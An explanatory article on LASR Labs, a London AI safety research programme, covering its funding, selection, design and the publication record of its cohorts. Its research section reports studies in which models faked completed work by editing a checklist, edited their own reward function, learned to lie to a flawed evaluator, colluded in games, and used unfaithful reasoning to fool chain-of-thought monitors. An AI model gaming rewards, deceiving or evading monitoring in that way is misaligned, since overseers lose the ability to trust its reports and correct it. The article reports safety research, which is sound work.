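# LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) and the reported outcomes of its cohorts

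## Where the programme came from and how it works

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) is a full-time research programme in London run by the charity Arcadia Impact. Teams of three or four people spend about three months writing a technical paper on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. An experienced researcher supervises each team, and the organisers provide an office, food, money for living expenses and day-to-day management. The programme is separate from the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a 2024 government-backed venture with the same acronym.

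The organisers aim the programme at people who want to join a technical AI safety team within about a year. Nawab (2026) advertised the Summer 2026 round on a mailing list for women in machine learning, describing the intended participants as "ready to move from learning about AI safety to actively contributing". Each round is meant to produce both a paper and a change of career, and the evidence about the programme concerns one or the other.

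### Origins and funding

The programme began as a student scheme under another organisation, AI Safety Hub. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, supported AI Safety Hub in September 2022. It later recommended a further £37,359 for the "Safety Labs" programme, which would match students researching AI safety questions with mentors.

By the summer of 2023 the scheme was called AI Safety Hub Labs and had 22 participants in five groups. AI Safety Hub described them as early-career researchers. They worked for 12 weeks, some part-time and some full-time, and were unpaid "due to funding constraints". A more senior researcher supervised each group, which was to produce a paper in the style of a machine learning conference or workshop. The organisers wrote that their original purpose was to get people started in AI safety research, and that the quality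 of the work had pleasantly surprised them. In the same write-up they advertised for people to organise the 2024 programme.

LASR Labs, "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs", invited applications by 24 April 2024 for a round from July to September. Participants would now work full-time and in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research centre and shared office. Its other tenants included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, and several training programmes. Open Philanthropy, which also funds LASR Labs, recommended £563,600 for LISA's general support.

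Arcadia Impact came to AI safety from student organising. Joe Hardie, one of its two directors, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview for *The Field Building Blog* that he had started a university group in effective altruism, a movement concerned with using evidence to do as much good as possible, and then joined others to do similar work across London's universities. When the organisation was still the London Effective Altruism Hub, Open Philanthropy recommended $445,000 for a coworking space and student groups at four London universities. A further £318,410 for university groups followed in November 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact*.

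Open Philanthropy later recommended £230,010 to LASR Labs for a fellowship to help people move into full-time AI safety careers. A larger grant of £1,256,600 went to Arcadia Impact in October 2024, according to *Arcadia Impact* by Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Open Philanthropy said this grant was for the coworking space, effective altruism groups, and AI safety projects including LASR Labs and Safe AI London, which runs introductory activities. Because the grant covered all of these, its size doesn't show how much LASR Labs costs.

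Arcadia counted 39 LASR participants in 2025, and the stipend in both of that year's rounds was £11,000 per participant. If everyone took it, stipends came to about £429,000, not including office space, food or salaries. Hardie put Arcadia's core budget for the year at about $1.6 million and its full-time staff at seven, two of whom worked mainly on LASR Labs. Open Philanthropy was the main funder, and Hardie told Gaspar that depending so heavily on one source was a risk because its priorities might change and replacements were hard to find.

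Arcadia was working on the programme before it became a registered charity. It registered on 27 February 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *ARCADIA IMPACT* entry. By then, the second round under the LASR name was under way.

### From application to paper

For its Summer 2025 round, LASR Labs accepted applications until 26 April, planned to make offers in early June and set 28 July as the first day. Applicants submitted a form with a CV and a few written answers, which staff and hired contractors reviewed almost entirely by hand. Candidates who passed this stage took a coding test, which Hardie described as a required part of selection, and then had an interview.

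Hardie said that "about 500" people had applied to the most recent round. The interview does not name the round, but other details suggest it was Summer 2025. Applications had just closed, and the previous cohort was still finishing most of its papers. Workshops and conferences had already accepted work from the "previous summer's round", which fits the Summer 2024 cohort. Hardie also called the UK's AI safety body the AI Security Institute, a name it took in February 2025, and mentioned a pilot that Arcadia was running "this summer".

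According to Arcadia Impact's spring 2026 job advert, *Operations Associate*, two cohorts had 39 participants in total. If about half of them joined in the summer, roughly one applicant in 25 got a place. People who pass a coding test and an interview at those odds might well have found research work without the programme, which makes it harder to tell how much it contributed to their later careers.

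The calls for applications set no fixed requirement for experience. In its call for the Winter 2027 round, LASR Labs said past participants included current undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety. Hardie described a somewhat narrower group to Gaspar, saying that most participants were on the more experienced side and typically understood AI safety fairly well before they applied, many having taken an introductory reading course. Hardie thought this might reflect where Arcadia advertised. The organisers also advertised more widely. Erin Robertson (2024), Hardie's co-director, sent the call for the Spring 2025 round to the same women's mailing list that Nawab later used.

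Participants arrive without a project and choose one in the opening week, which the organisers call week 0. They study a few proposed projects, learn about the research agendas behind them and assess how each might reduce the risks from AI. The organisers want them to develop "research taste", the ability to judge which questions are worth working on. In the Winter 2027 call, the organisers argued that choosing a question is a research decision because two projects of equal quality can differ enormously in importance. At the end of the week, participants state their preferences and the staff match them into teams. The organisers say that everyone in 2023 got one of their top-rated projects.

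Supervisors have mostly come from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Apollo Research and leading UK universities. LASR Labs named six for the Winter 2026 round. Their topics included mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations take place inside a model), evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested) and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to have some fault so that they can study it). The organisers list Felix Hofstätter of Apollo Research, who was a participant in 2023, among their recent supervisors.

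Teams spend the remaining 12 weeks on their research, working together in the office. The staff provide workshops on writing and engineering, talks by outside researchers, career coaching and help with staying on schedule. In 2024 all of this support was optional except the help with staying on schedule, which the organisers called accountability.

Each team has to write a paper and submit it in one of three forms:

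- A **preprint** is a paper that its authors put online without peer review.
- A **workshop paper** has won acceptance at a specialist meeting attached to a conference, where review is usually lighter than at the conference itself.
- A **main-conference paper** has passed the review of the conference proper. In machine learning the best-known conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

Any of the three meets the programme's requirement, so a team can complete the round without an outside reviewer approving its work. Some teams may also not finish within the calendar year. In its advert, Arcadia credits the 39 participants of 2025 with nine papers, but teams of four or fewer would have numbered at least ten. Either some teams were larger than advertised or at least one team had no paper to count by then.

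### How the design changed

The table shows how the organisers described the design of six rounds in their calls for applications and, for 2023, in their write-up afterwards.

| Round | Dates and length | Pay | Visa help | Skills asked for | Stated aim | Guidance on automating research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Hub Labs, 2023 | Summer 2023; 12 weeks, part-time or full-time | None | None mentioned | None listed | Help people start AI safety research | None mentioned |
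| LASR Labs, Summer 2024 | 1 July to 20 September 2024; 12 weeks | Travel and weekday meals; no stipend mentioned | Letters of recommendation; participants get their own visas | Strong quantitative skills, some machine learning, practicality, clear communication | Publish a paper that contributes to AI safety | None mentioned |
| LASR Labs, Spring 2025 | 10 February to 9 May 2025; 13 weeks | £11,000, food and travel | Support with visas | As in Summer 2024 | Reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI | None mentioned |
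| LASR Labs, Summer 2025 | 28 July to 24 October 2025; 13 weeks | £11,000, food and travel | Support with visas | Machine learning engineering, research ability, clear communication | As in Spring 2025 | None mentioned |
| LASR Labs, Summer 2026 | 20 July to 16 October 2026; 13 weeks | £11,000, food and travel | Support through the Government Authorised Exchange scheme | As in Summer 2025 | Reduce existential risk from advanced AI | Yes |
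| LASR Labs, Winter 2027 | 11 January to 9 April 2027; 13 weeks | £15,000, food and flights | As in Summer 2026 | As in Summer 2025 | As in Summer 2026 | Yes |

Another round ran from January to April 2026, between the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 cohorts. According to the LASR Labs website, it lasted 13 weeks and paid a stipend of £11,000.

Pay changed the most. Participants in 2023 had to live on savings or fit the research around a job, and LASR offered only travel and weekday meals in its Summer 2024 call. It introduced a stipend of £11,000 (about £850 a week) in Spring 2025, and the stipend for Winter 2027 is £15,000 (about £1,150 a week), 36 per cent more. Help with visas grew over the same period, from letters of recommendation to support through a government scheme for temporary work and training placements. Both changes make the programme practical for people who could not otherwise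 afford three months in London or get permission to work there.

The thirteenth week gave teams more time for research. In Summer 2024, participants spent the first of their 12 weeks assessing about 12 projects, which left 11 weeks for the paper. From Spring 2025, teams had a full 12 weeks for research after week 0, and the organisers cut the list of projects to "a handful".

The entry requirements rose with the Summer 2025 round. The organisers began asking for experience of machine learning engineering, where they had previously asked for "at least some machine learning experience". They also replaced "practicality" with "research ability", which included being able to develop a theory of change, an account of how a project's results would lead to the intended impact. For a fuller description of the skills they valued, they referred applicants to a guide to empirical alignment research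 by the researcher Ethan Perez. Because the organisers used different criteria to select cohorts before and after this change, differences in the cohorts' results would partly reflect differences in who was admitted.

The new statement of aim may matter less than it appears to. Existential risk, which covers any route to human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, is broader than loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. But the organisers used both terms at about the same time. They still wrote of loss of control on the Winter 2026 website, but referred to existential risk in what appears to be the application post for that round. In both periods they asked for "action-relevant questions tackling concrete threat models", meaning research on specific ways in which AI could cause harm.

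By Summer 2026, LASR Labs offered guidance on automating research, or using AI tools to do parts of the work. For Winter 2027, the organisers listed an interest in "augmented/automated research skills" among the reasons to choose LASR Labs over similar programmes such as MATS, PIBBSS, the Pivotal Research Fellowship and ERA. They also put more weight on the finished paper, contrasting their teams with programmes built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration.

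The organisers have explained few of these adjustments. The 2023 round was unpaid for lack of money. Hardie also told Gaspar that Arcadia was giving more attention to experienced professionals because more of them wanted to contribute after ChatGPT made AI's abilities obvious. Hardie was speaking of the charity as a whole, though the stricter requirements at LASR Labs suggest the same shift. The organisers wrote in the Winter 2027 call that hiring managers at AI safety organisations named research taste as one of the most important skills they look for. The calls don't explain the extra week, the higher stipend or the guidance on automation, so these could equally be responses to earlier cohorts' experience, competition from other programmes or a larger budget.

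## What the teams' research found

The 2023 and Summer 2024 cohorts produced five papers each. Four of the ten examine how language models represent information internally. Most of the others examine how models respond to rewards or what rewards can and can't express. The most substantial paper, from Summer 2024, identified a flaw in a popular tool for studying language models.

### Feature absorption

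A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers call these numbers activations and the running list that passes between layers the residual stream. A common hypothesis is that each feature, or concept the model uses, corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. A model has more features than numbers to store them in, so the directions overlap and a single number rarely has a clear meaning.

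A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to pull the features apart. Its encoder converts an activation *a* into a much longer list of values *f*, and its decoder uses *f* to rebuild the activation as closely as it can:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

*â* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Each *W* is a table of learned weights, each *b* is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The entries in *f* are latents, and a latent "fires" when its value is above zero. Training minimises the difference between *a* and *â*, usually plus a penalty on the sum of the latents so that only a few fire on any one token. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature, so they can see which concepts are present.

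Larger SAEs tend to divide features more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. Where a small SAE has a single latent for mathematics, a larger one may have separate latents for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an example in which one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". This splitting does little harm, because a researcher can find both latents and treat them as a pair.

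The team also found a more troublesome pattern, which they named feature absorption. For example, a latent appears to fire on every word that starts with S, but it doesn't fire on a few of them, and a more specific latent fires instead. They traced the problem to the pressure for sparsity.

Two features, "starts with S" and "is the word *short*", are enough to show why. The second implies the first. If the features are perpendicular directions of length 1, the activation for "snake" is the S direction alone, and the activation for "short" is the sum of the two directions. In the obvious arrangement, each feature has its own latent, and both latents fire on "short".

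The SAE can produce the same reconstruction with only one latent firing. Its "short" latent can add both directions to the output, while its S latent subtracts the "short" direction from the signal it responds to. On "short", the S latent's value is then 1 − 1 = 0. The table compares the penalties, using the frequencies from the team's toy model.

| Token | Share of tokens | Latents firing without absorption | Penalty | Latents firing with absorption | Penalty |
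|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S, but isn't "short" | 20% | S | 1 | S | 1 |
| "short" | 5% | S and "short" | 2 | "short" | 1 |
| Anything else | 75% | Neither | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | | 0.25 |

Both arrangements rebuild every activation exactly, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The team proved more generally that greater absorption means a smaller average penalty whenever the two features sometimes occur together. The average penalty is *p*(2 − δ) + *q*, where δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), *p* is how often the two features occur together, and *q* is how often the general one occurs alone.

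The proof covers one family of weights, so it doesn't establish that training always ends in absorption. The team also trained an SAE on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second feature could occur only alongside the first, the SAE learned the absorbing arrangement for those two and still recovered the other two.

Real features are messier, so the team tried some variations. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent still fired when both features were present, but weakly. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time. Absorption also appeared in an SAE of a different design, which has no sparsity penalty and instead limits how many latents can fire. The easiest repair, changing how the SAE enforces sparsity, therefore doesn't help,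 because sparsity itself causes absorption.

The team looked for absorption in real language models by testing for each token's first letter, a feature with a known right answer. They gave the model a few worked examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") followed by a new word. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the letter directly from the model's activation, on 80 per cent of the tokens and tested it on the rest. If the probe identifies a token's first letter but the SAE's latent for that letter stays at zero, the activation contained information that the latent failed to capture.

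Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs trained on that model. The team examined the SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and trained its own on the first eight layers of two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

No Gemma Scope SAE matched the probe. In SAEs where few latents fired at once, the first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs where many latents fired at once, the first-letter latents missed fewer words but were wrong more often. The best results came with roughly 25 to 50 latents firing per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, although the best number differed from letter to letter.

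In one example of absorption, latent 6510 in a layer 3 SAE appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S words it detects, was 0.81 out of 1. It didn't fire on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, did. Latent 1085 was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount.

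Switching off latent 1085 affected the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other latent did. After the team removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed information to answer.

The team then counted such cases across SAEs. A word counted only if the probe identified its letter, every first-letter latent stayed at zero, and one other latent pointed in the probe's direction and affected the answer much more than the rest. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

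The count is probably too low, because it leaves out words where several latents share the absorption or where the main latent fires weakly. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma, because by about layer 18 the model has moved the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so switching off latents on the original word has little effect.

A bigger limitation is that the team studied spelling, where every label is certain and every implication holds without exception. Neither is true of the things researchers would most like to detect, such as bias or deception. The toy results with imperfect overlap suggest that absorption would occur there too, but the team didn't measure it. If it does, a latent that appears to detect deception could miss particular kinds of deception without any sign of a fault.

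Chanin and colleagues didn't solve the problem. They suggested trying training methods that account for groups or hierarchies of latents, or building on Meta-SAEs, in which researchers train a second SAE on the first one's decoder. Other researchers had used Meta-SAEs to break a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

They also proposed a way to measure absorption that takes less compute, based on how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. It doesn't require experiments that switch latents off, so it works at every layer and could serve as a routine check on new SAE designs.

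The team could draw on the expertise of David Chanin and Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote both the paper and SAELens, the software the team used to train its SAEs. The work continued after the programme's 11 weeks of research, since a later version of the paper cites a conference paper from 2025.

### Stable regions and what came of them

Another Summer 2024 team worked with Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research on what happens when researchers alter a model's activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two prompts after the first layer, changed one into the other in small steps, and measured how far the model's final activations had shifted at each step. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in".

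For pairs like this one, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle and then barely changed again. For prompts with closer meanings, such as two that ended in "breathtaking" and "spectacular", the output changed at a steady rate. The team inferred that activation space contains stable regions, within which the model's output stays much the same, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

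The team then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. Models with random weights had almost none. The connection with meaning is less certain, because the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. The team saw similar regions in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

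The same team used this behaviour to test SAEs. If an activation were just a "bag" of latents, any plausible collection of latents should produce an activation that behaves like a real one. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations in several ways and moved real activations towards them in 100 steps.

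When the target was another real activation, the output changed fastest at step 41 on average, compared with step 52 for a random target. For artificial activations made from latents that fire about as often as the originals, the average was step 50. Also matching the angles between latents lowered it to step 43, close to the result for real activations.

Distance explains part of that improvement, because the more carefully built targets also lay closer to the starting point. When the team measured each step as a percentage of the distance, randomly chosen latents came slightly closer to real behaviour than carefully matched ones (0.19 against 0.22, where 0 is a perfect match). The second experiment gives firmer evidence, because it took more noise to change the output with real activations than with any of the artificial ones. This suggests that a list of active latents leaves out something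 that affects the model's behaviour. Both experiments used only one layer of GPT-2 small.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) extended this work to newer models in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, which cites both LASR papers among the studies it built on. The group, led by the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found that real activations lie in distinct "basins" and that successive layers move altered activations back towards more natural regions.

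They could also distinguish real activations from artificial ones with the same mean and covariance, using only the change in an activation's length as it passed through a few layers. They scored between 0.965 and 0.997 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports the earlier finding in GPT-2 that matching simple statistics doesn't reproduce a real activation.

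The Goodfire group also used the basins in steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make a model switch from English to Chinese, they adjusted the vector's strength for each token so that the token's activation landed in the Chinese basin. On web text from outside Wikipedia, this raised the share of Chinese tokens to 77.9 per cent, from 74.8 per cent with the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but the 2024 papers had offered no such application.

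The programme's contribution here is hard to separate from Heimersheim's. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel described the flat regions in GPT-2 in July 2024, before either LASR paper appeared, and Heimersheim co-wrote two of the later studies that Finlayson and colleagues cite.

A 2023 team studied Contrast Consistent Search (CCS), a way of reading a model's internals that trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones without labelled examples. According to AI Safety Hub, the team found another training objective that produced similar probes, which helps to explain what CCS detects. They also found attacks that made models answer questions wrongly while CCS stayed fairly accurate. However, they used labelled examples to choose a setting in their objective, which gave up one of CCS's main advantages, and they had not yet confirmed the results on more models and datasets.

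### Rewards, deception and collusion

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. In 2024, Denison and colleagues showed that models trained on a series of easily gamed tasks could go on to more serious cheating, such as editing their own reward function. Later that year, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues found in *Honesty to Subterfuge* that some of this cheating could emerge without any such training.

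One team gave four OpenAI models repeated attempts at a task within a single conversation. After each failure, the team showed the model its score and told it to reflect on how to improve. In one task, the model could succeed only by editing a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete.

GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2 per cent of the conversations with repeated attempts. For GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97 per cent. More capable models cheated more often and after fewer rounds of reflection.

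A safety test that allows only one attempt could therefore miss behaviour that appears after a few more. The figures don't measure how often these models would cheat in ordinary use, because the tasks offered no honest way to win. Some of the cheating was also less deliberate than it looked. In some transcripts the model tried to finish the work on the checklist, although according to the prompt it was too late. Reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to edit its reward function.

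The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on successful attempts. In two of the three runs that used examples from repeated-attempt conversations, the model later edited its reward function, though rarely. It never did so in the three runs that used examples from single attempts, but two of those ended early for lack of successful examples, so the comparison rests on very little data. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments were too small to support firm conclusions about commercial training.

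A 2023 team had already studied how deception changes as models grow. They trained language models using an evaluator that made systematic mistakes, and the models learned to lie, sometimes without believing the lies, by the team's measure of belief. Larger models learned to lie from fewer evaluator mistakes, and their lying carried over to new contexts. AI Safety Hub noted that the team studied only deception that arises from a badly specified goal and assumed that the models had no self-awareness.

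Another 2023 team studied which features a model relies on after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. The model tended to rely on the features that were easiest to extract from the original model, even when those were imperfect shortcuts. When the right features were hard to extract, it needed more training evidence to overcome the shortcuts. The team did relatively little fine-tuning, and their largest model was GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), so the result may not hold for larger models or longer training.

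A more theoretical project compared 17 ways of specifying a task in reinforcement learning. The usual way is a reward function that gives each step a numerical score, but some natural tasks can't be expressed in that form. The team ranked the methods by working out which ones could express everything that another could. The ranking counts only tasks that a method can express exactly, not those it can closely approximate. Some of the methods might also need changes before anyone could use them in practice.

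The remaining 2023 team studied collusion, in which AI agents learn to benefit jointly at the expense of others. They formally defined collusion for a broad class of games and proposed three ways of changing a game to discourage it. They proved that these work in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game about cooperation, and confirmed this with simple learning agents. They left more complex games and the cost of making the changes to future work.

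### Topics of the later cohorts

In its 2026 calls for applications, LASR Labs described recent work by topic and supervisor without naming individual papers. The Winter 2026 topics included interpretability, training dynamics (how a model's behaviour develops during training), and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The Winter 2027 call added constitutional AI, which uses a written set of principles to train a model. Other teams have worked on AI control and hidden communication between models.

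## How many papers were accepted, and where

Workshops and conferences have accepted at least 11 of roughly 14 papers from the 2023, Summer 2024 and Spring 2025 cohorts. Seven of the 11 were accepted only at workshops, and four appear to have been accepted at a main conference. The organisers reported these results in separate posts over about three years, and sometimes combined cohorts.

| Cohort | Organisers' count | When they gave it | Venues |
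|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 of 5 accepted, 2 under review | Late 2023 | NeurIPS workshops |
| 2023, updated | 4 of 5 accepted | Spring 2024 | NeurIPS workshops and ICLR |
| Summer 2024 | 5 of 5 accepted | Spring 2025 | NeurIPS workshops |
| Spring 2025 | 50 per cent accepted | Early 2026 | NeurIPS |
| Summer 2025 and later | None given | – | – |

### The 2023 and 2024 cohorts

According to AI Safety Hub's write-up of the 2023 round, three papers were accepted at NeurIPS workshops. The collusion paper was accepted at MASec, a workshop on security among interacting AI agents. The papers on Contrast Consistent Search and on fine-tuning with rewards were accepted at SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language models. The papers on deception and on ways of specifying a task were still under review at the time.

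By the following April, LASR Labs had told applicants for the Summer 2024 round that four of the five groups had papers at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, up from three. The three earlier acceptances were all at NeurIPS workshops, so ICLR presumably accepted one of the two papers that had been under review. Robertson repeated the figure in October 2024, and it was still four in spring 2025.

That spring, LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS workshops had accepted all five of its 2024 papers. NeurIPS's records confirm this for the paper on feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues presented at a 2024 workshop on interpretable AI. Its title there was slightly different and limited it to "Spelling Tasks".

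### Three NeurIPS papers from two cohorts

In early 2026, while recruiting for its Summer 2026 round, LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS had accepted "50% of papers in our spring 2025 cohort". In the same sentence, it mentioned "even an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025", which most readers would assume came from that cohort. NeurIPS shows most accepted papers as posters and picks only a small number for talks.

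NeurIPS lists *A is for Absorption* among its 2025 orals, but Chanin and colleagues began the work in the Summer 2024 cohort. The paper counts towards two of the organisers' claims, as a 2024 workshop paper and as a 2025 conference paper, so adding up the claims would count it twice.

NeurIPS announced its decisions about a year after the Summer 2024 round ended. By then the team had broadened the paper from a case study of spelling into a more general argument, so the acceptance partly reflects work done after the round.

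In August 2026 LASR Labs described its recent highlights as three papers at the NeurIPS 2025 main conference, one of them an oral, and a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop. This wording doesn't tie the results to one cohort. Besides the absorption paper, the other two were:

- *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, on a cheap way to flag conversations in which a model's mistakes could cause serious harm.
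- *CoT Red-Handed*, on whether one model can catch another misbehaving by reading its written reasoning.

NeurIPS published McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) and Arnav, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2025) in its main conference track. Both teams credited "LASR Labs 2025" without naming a season, but the dates suggest the spring round, which ended on 9 May. In a blog post about their paper, *Unfaithful Reasoning Can Fool Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Arnav and colleagues described the research as complete on 2 June, eight weeks before the summer round began. McKenzie's team submitted their paper to a workshop with a 19 May deadline.

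If those two papers are the 50 per cent, the Spring 2025 cohort produced four. That fits Arcadia's figure of nine papers from the two 2025 cohorts, which would leave five for the summer. Five participants worked on *CoT Red-Handed*, so at least one team was also larger than advertised. The figure of four is still an inference, and the total could be higher if the organisers also counted NeurIPS workshop papers.

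The best paper award probably refers to the paper on high-stakes interactions. In July 2025, McKenzie presented it in the first of four contributed talks at an ICML workshop on actionable interpretability, meaning research on models' internals that people can put to practical use. The organisers of the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) accepted about 80 papers, so this was one of the few they chose for a talk. Neither the workshop's programme nor its list of posters mentions an award, so the only evidence for it is LASR Labs' own statement.

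### Cohorts without a count

LASR Labs' calls for applications include no acceptance figures for the Summer 2025, Winter 2026 or Summer 2026 cohorts. None of the Summer 2025 papers could have been among the three at NeurIPS 2025, because the conference's acceptances were out by 23 September 2025, when the University of Central Florida announced its own (UCF, 2025), and the summer round ended a month later.

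Jannes Elstner and teammates published an interim report from a Summer 2025 project and directed readers to the full paper on LASR's website. The missing count for that cohort may only mean that papers are still under review, as two from 2023 were when the organisers first reported on them, or it could mean that the results were less impressive. Organisers who are recruiting have a reason to highlight their best cohort, so the published figures are more likely to overstate the programme's usual record than to understate it.

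### What an acceptance is worth

It is much harder to get a paper into a main conference than into a workshop. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of the papers submitted to its main conference, and it ranks first among artificial intelligence publications by Google Scholar's measure of citations. UCF described NeurIPS workshops as "a less formal setting for the exchange of ideas".

Workshops differ in how strict they are, and many don't publish an acceptance rate. The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability gave none with its list of posters, but the posters are numbered up to 160. If those are submission numbers, it accepted about half. It took short papers of up to four pages, and it reviewed papers already accepted by ICML for relevance only. Its deadline was ten days after the Spring 2025 round ended, and it announced decisions a month later. A team can therefore have a workshop paper accepted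 within weeks of finishing the programme, while a conference paper takes months at best.

The 100 per cent figure for 2024 is for workshops, while the 50 per cent figure for Spring 2025 appears to be for the main conference, so the difference between them isn't a decline. Main-conference acceptances rose from one paper in five for each of the first two cohorts to two in four for Spring 2025. The absorption paper needed an extra year to be accepted at a main conference, whereas the Spring 2025 papers took about four months.

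Even that improvement could easily be chance, because the numbers are so small. Taking 2023 and 2024 together, nine of ten papers won acceptance somewhere. One way to express the uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The "true rate" here is the share of papers that would succeed if the programme ran many more rounds under the same conditions. The simplest formula gives an impossible range of 71 to 109 per cent, so statisticians prefer the Wilson interval for small samples:

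(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share (0.9), *n* is the number of papers (10) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is 0.79 ± 0.19, or about 60 to 98 per cent. With some luck, a programme that usually gets 60 per cent of its papers accepted could have produced this record, as could one that gets nearly all of them accepted.

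The acceptance rate for a single cohort is even less certain. Four acceptances out of five papers gives a range of 38 to 96 per cent, and five out of five gives 57 to 100 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the rise between 2023 and 2024 is no evidence of progress. Two out of four gives a range of 15 to 85 per cent.

The real uncertainty is even larger, because the formula treats each paper as an independent draw. In 2024, a single team wrote two of the five papers, and in 2023, two of the first three acceptances came from the same workshop. Teams can also submit a rejected paper to another venue, so the share of papers eventually accepted will be higher than the share of submissions accepted.

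### Whether publication is a good measure

The main argument for counting acceptances is that people outside the programme decide them. Reviewers check whether a result is new, whether the evidence supports it and whether other researchers can follow it. This matters for LASR Labs because it requires only that a team finish and submit a paper, and nearly everything else known about its results comes from the organisers.

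Publication also helps the participants. Until early 2026, the organisers recommended the programme to people "hoping to publish in academia". In August 2026, LASR Labs instead presented the paper as a way to help participants get a job in AI safety, offering them "a published result and evidence that you can do research". An employer who has never met an applicant can look up the paper and see which conference accepted it, which may help someone moving from another field more than a supervisor's private recommendation would.

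Reviewers don't judge whether a paper makes AI safer. Srinivas helped organise a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on explainable AI, a field that overlaps with interpretability. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas recalled that top conferences were publishing many new methods but far fewer papers on their practical impact. Authors often justified their work by its value in high-stakes settings without demonstrating that value. For a later position paper, Srinivas and co-authors analysed recent ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR papers and surveyed practitioners. They concluded that explanations, including those from sparse autoencoders, rarely influence real work.

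This criticism is directly relevant to LASR Labs, since two of its three NeurIPS 2025 papers concern models' internals. It applies only partly to *A is for Absorption*, because the team showed that a popular method was unreliable instead of proposing another. The paper on high-stakes interactions does propose a method with a practical purpose. McKenzie and colleagues tested it on six existing datasets and judged it probably good enough for a first filter in commercial systems. Reviewers could assess those tests, but the paper's acceptance isn't evidence that any company later used the method.

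Conferences also miss some useful work. AI safety researchers often publish first on forums or their own websites, and early ideas may not suit a conference paper. Such ideas are hard to include even in a survey of the whole field. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes its coverage as mostly "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which a researcher can already write a paper. If LASR Labs chose its projects to maximise acceptances, it would have a reason to avoid less developed questions, even important ones.

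A paper's venue doesn't always indicate whether other researchers will use it. According to the organisers, the two 2024 papers on stable regions and artificial activations reached only workshops, but the group led by Goodfire built on both in 2026.

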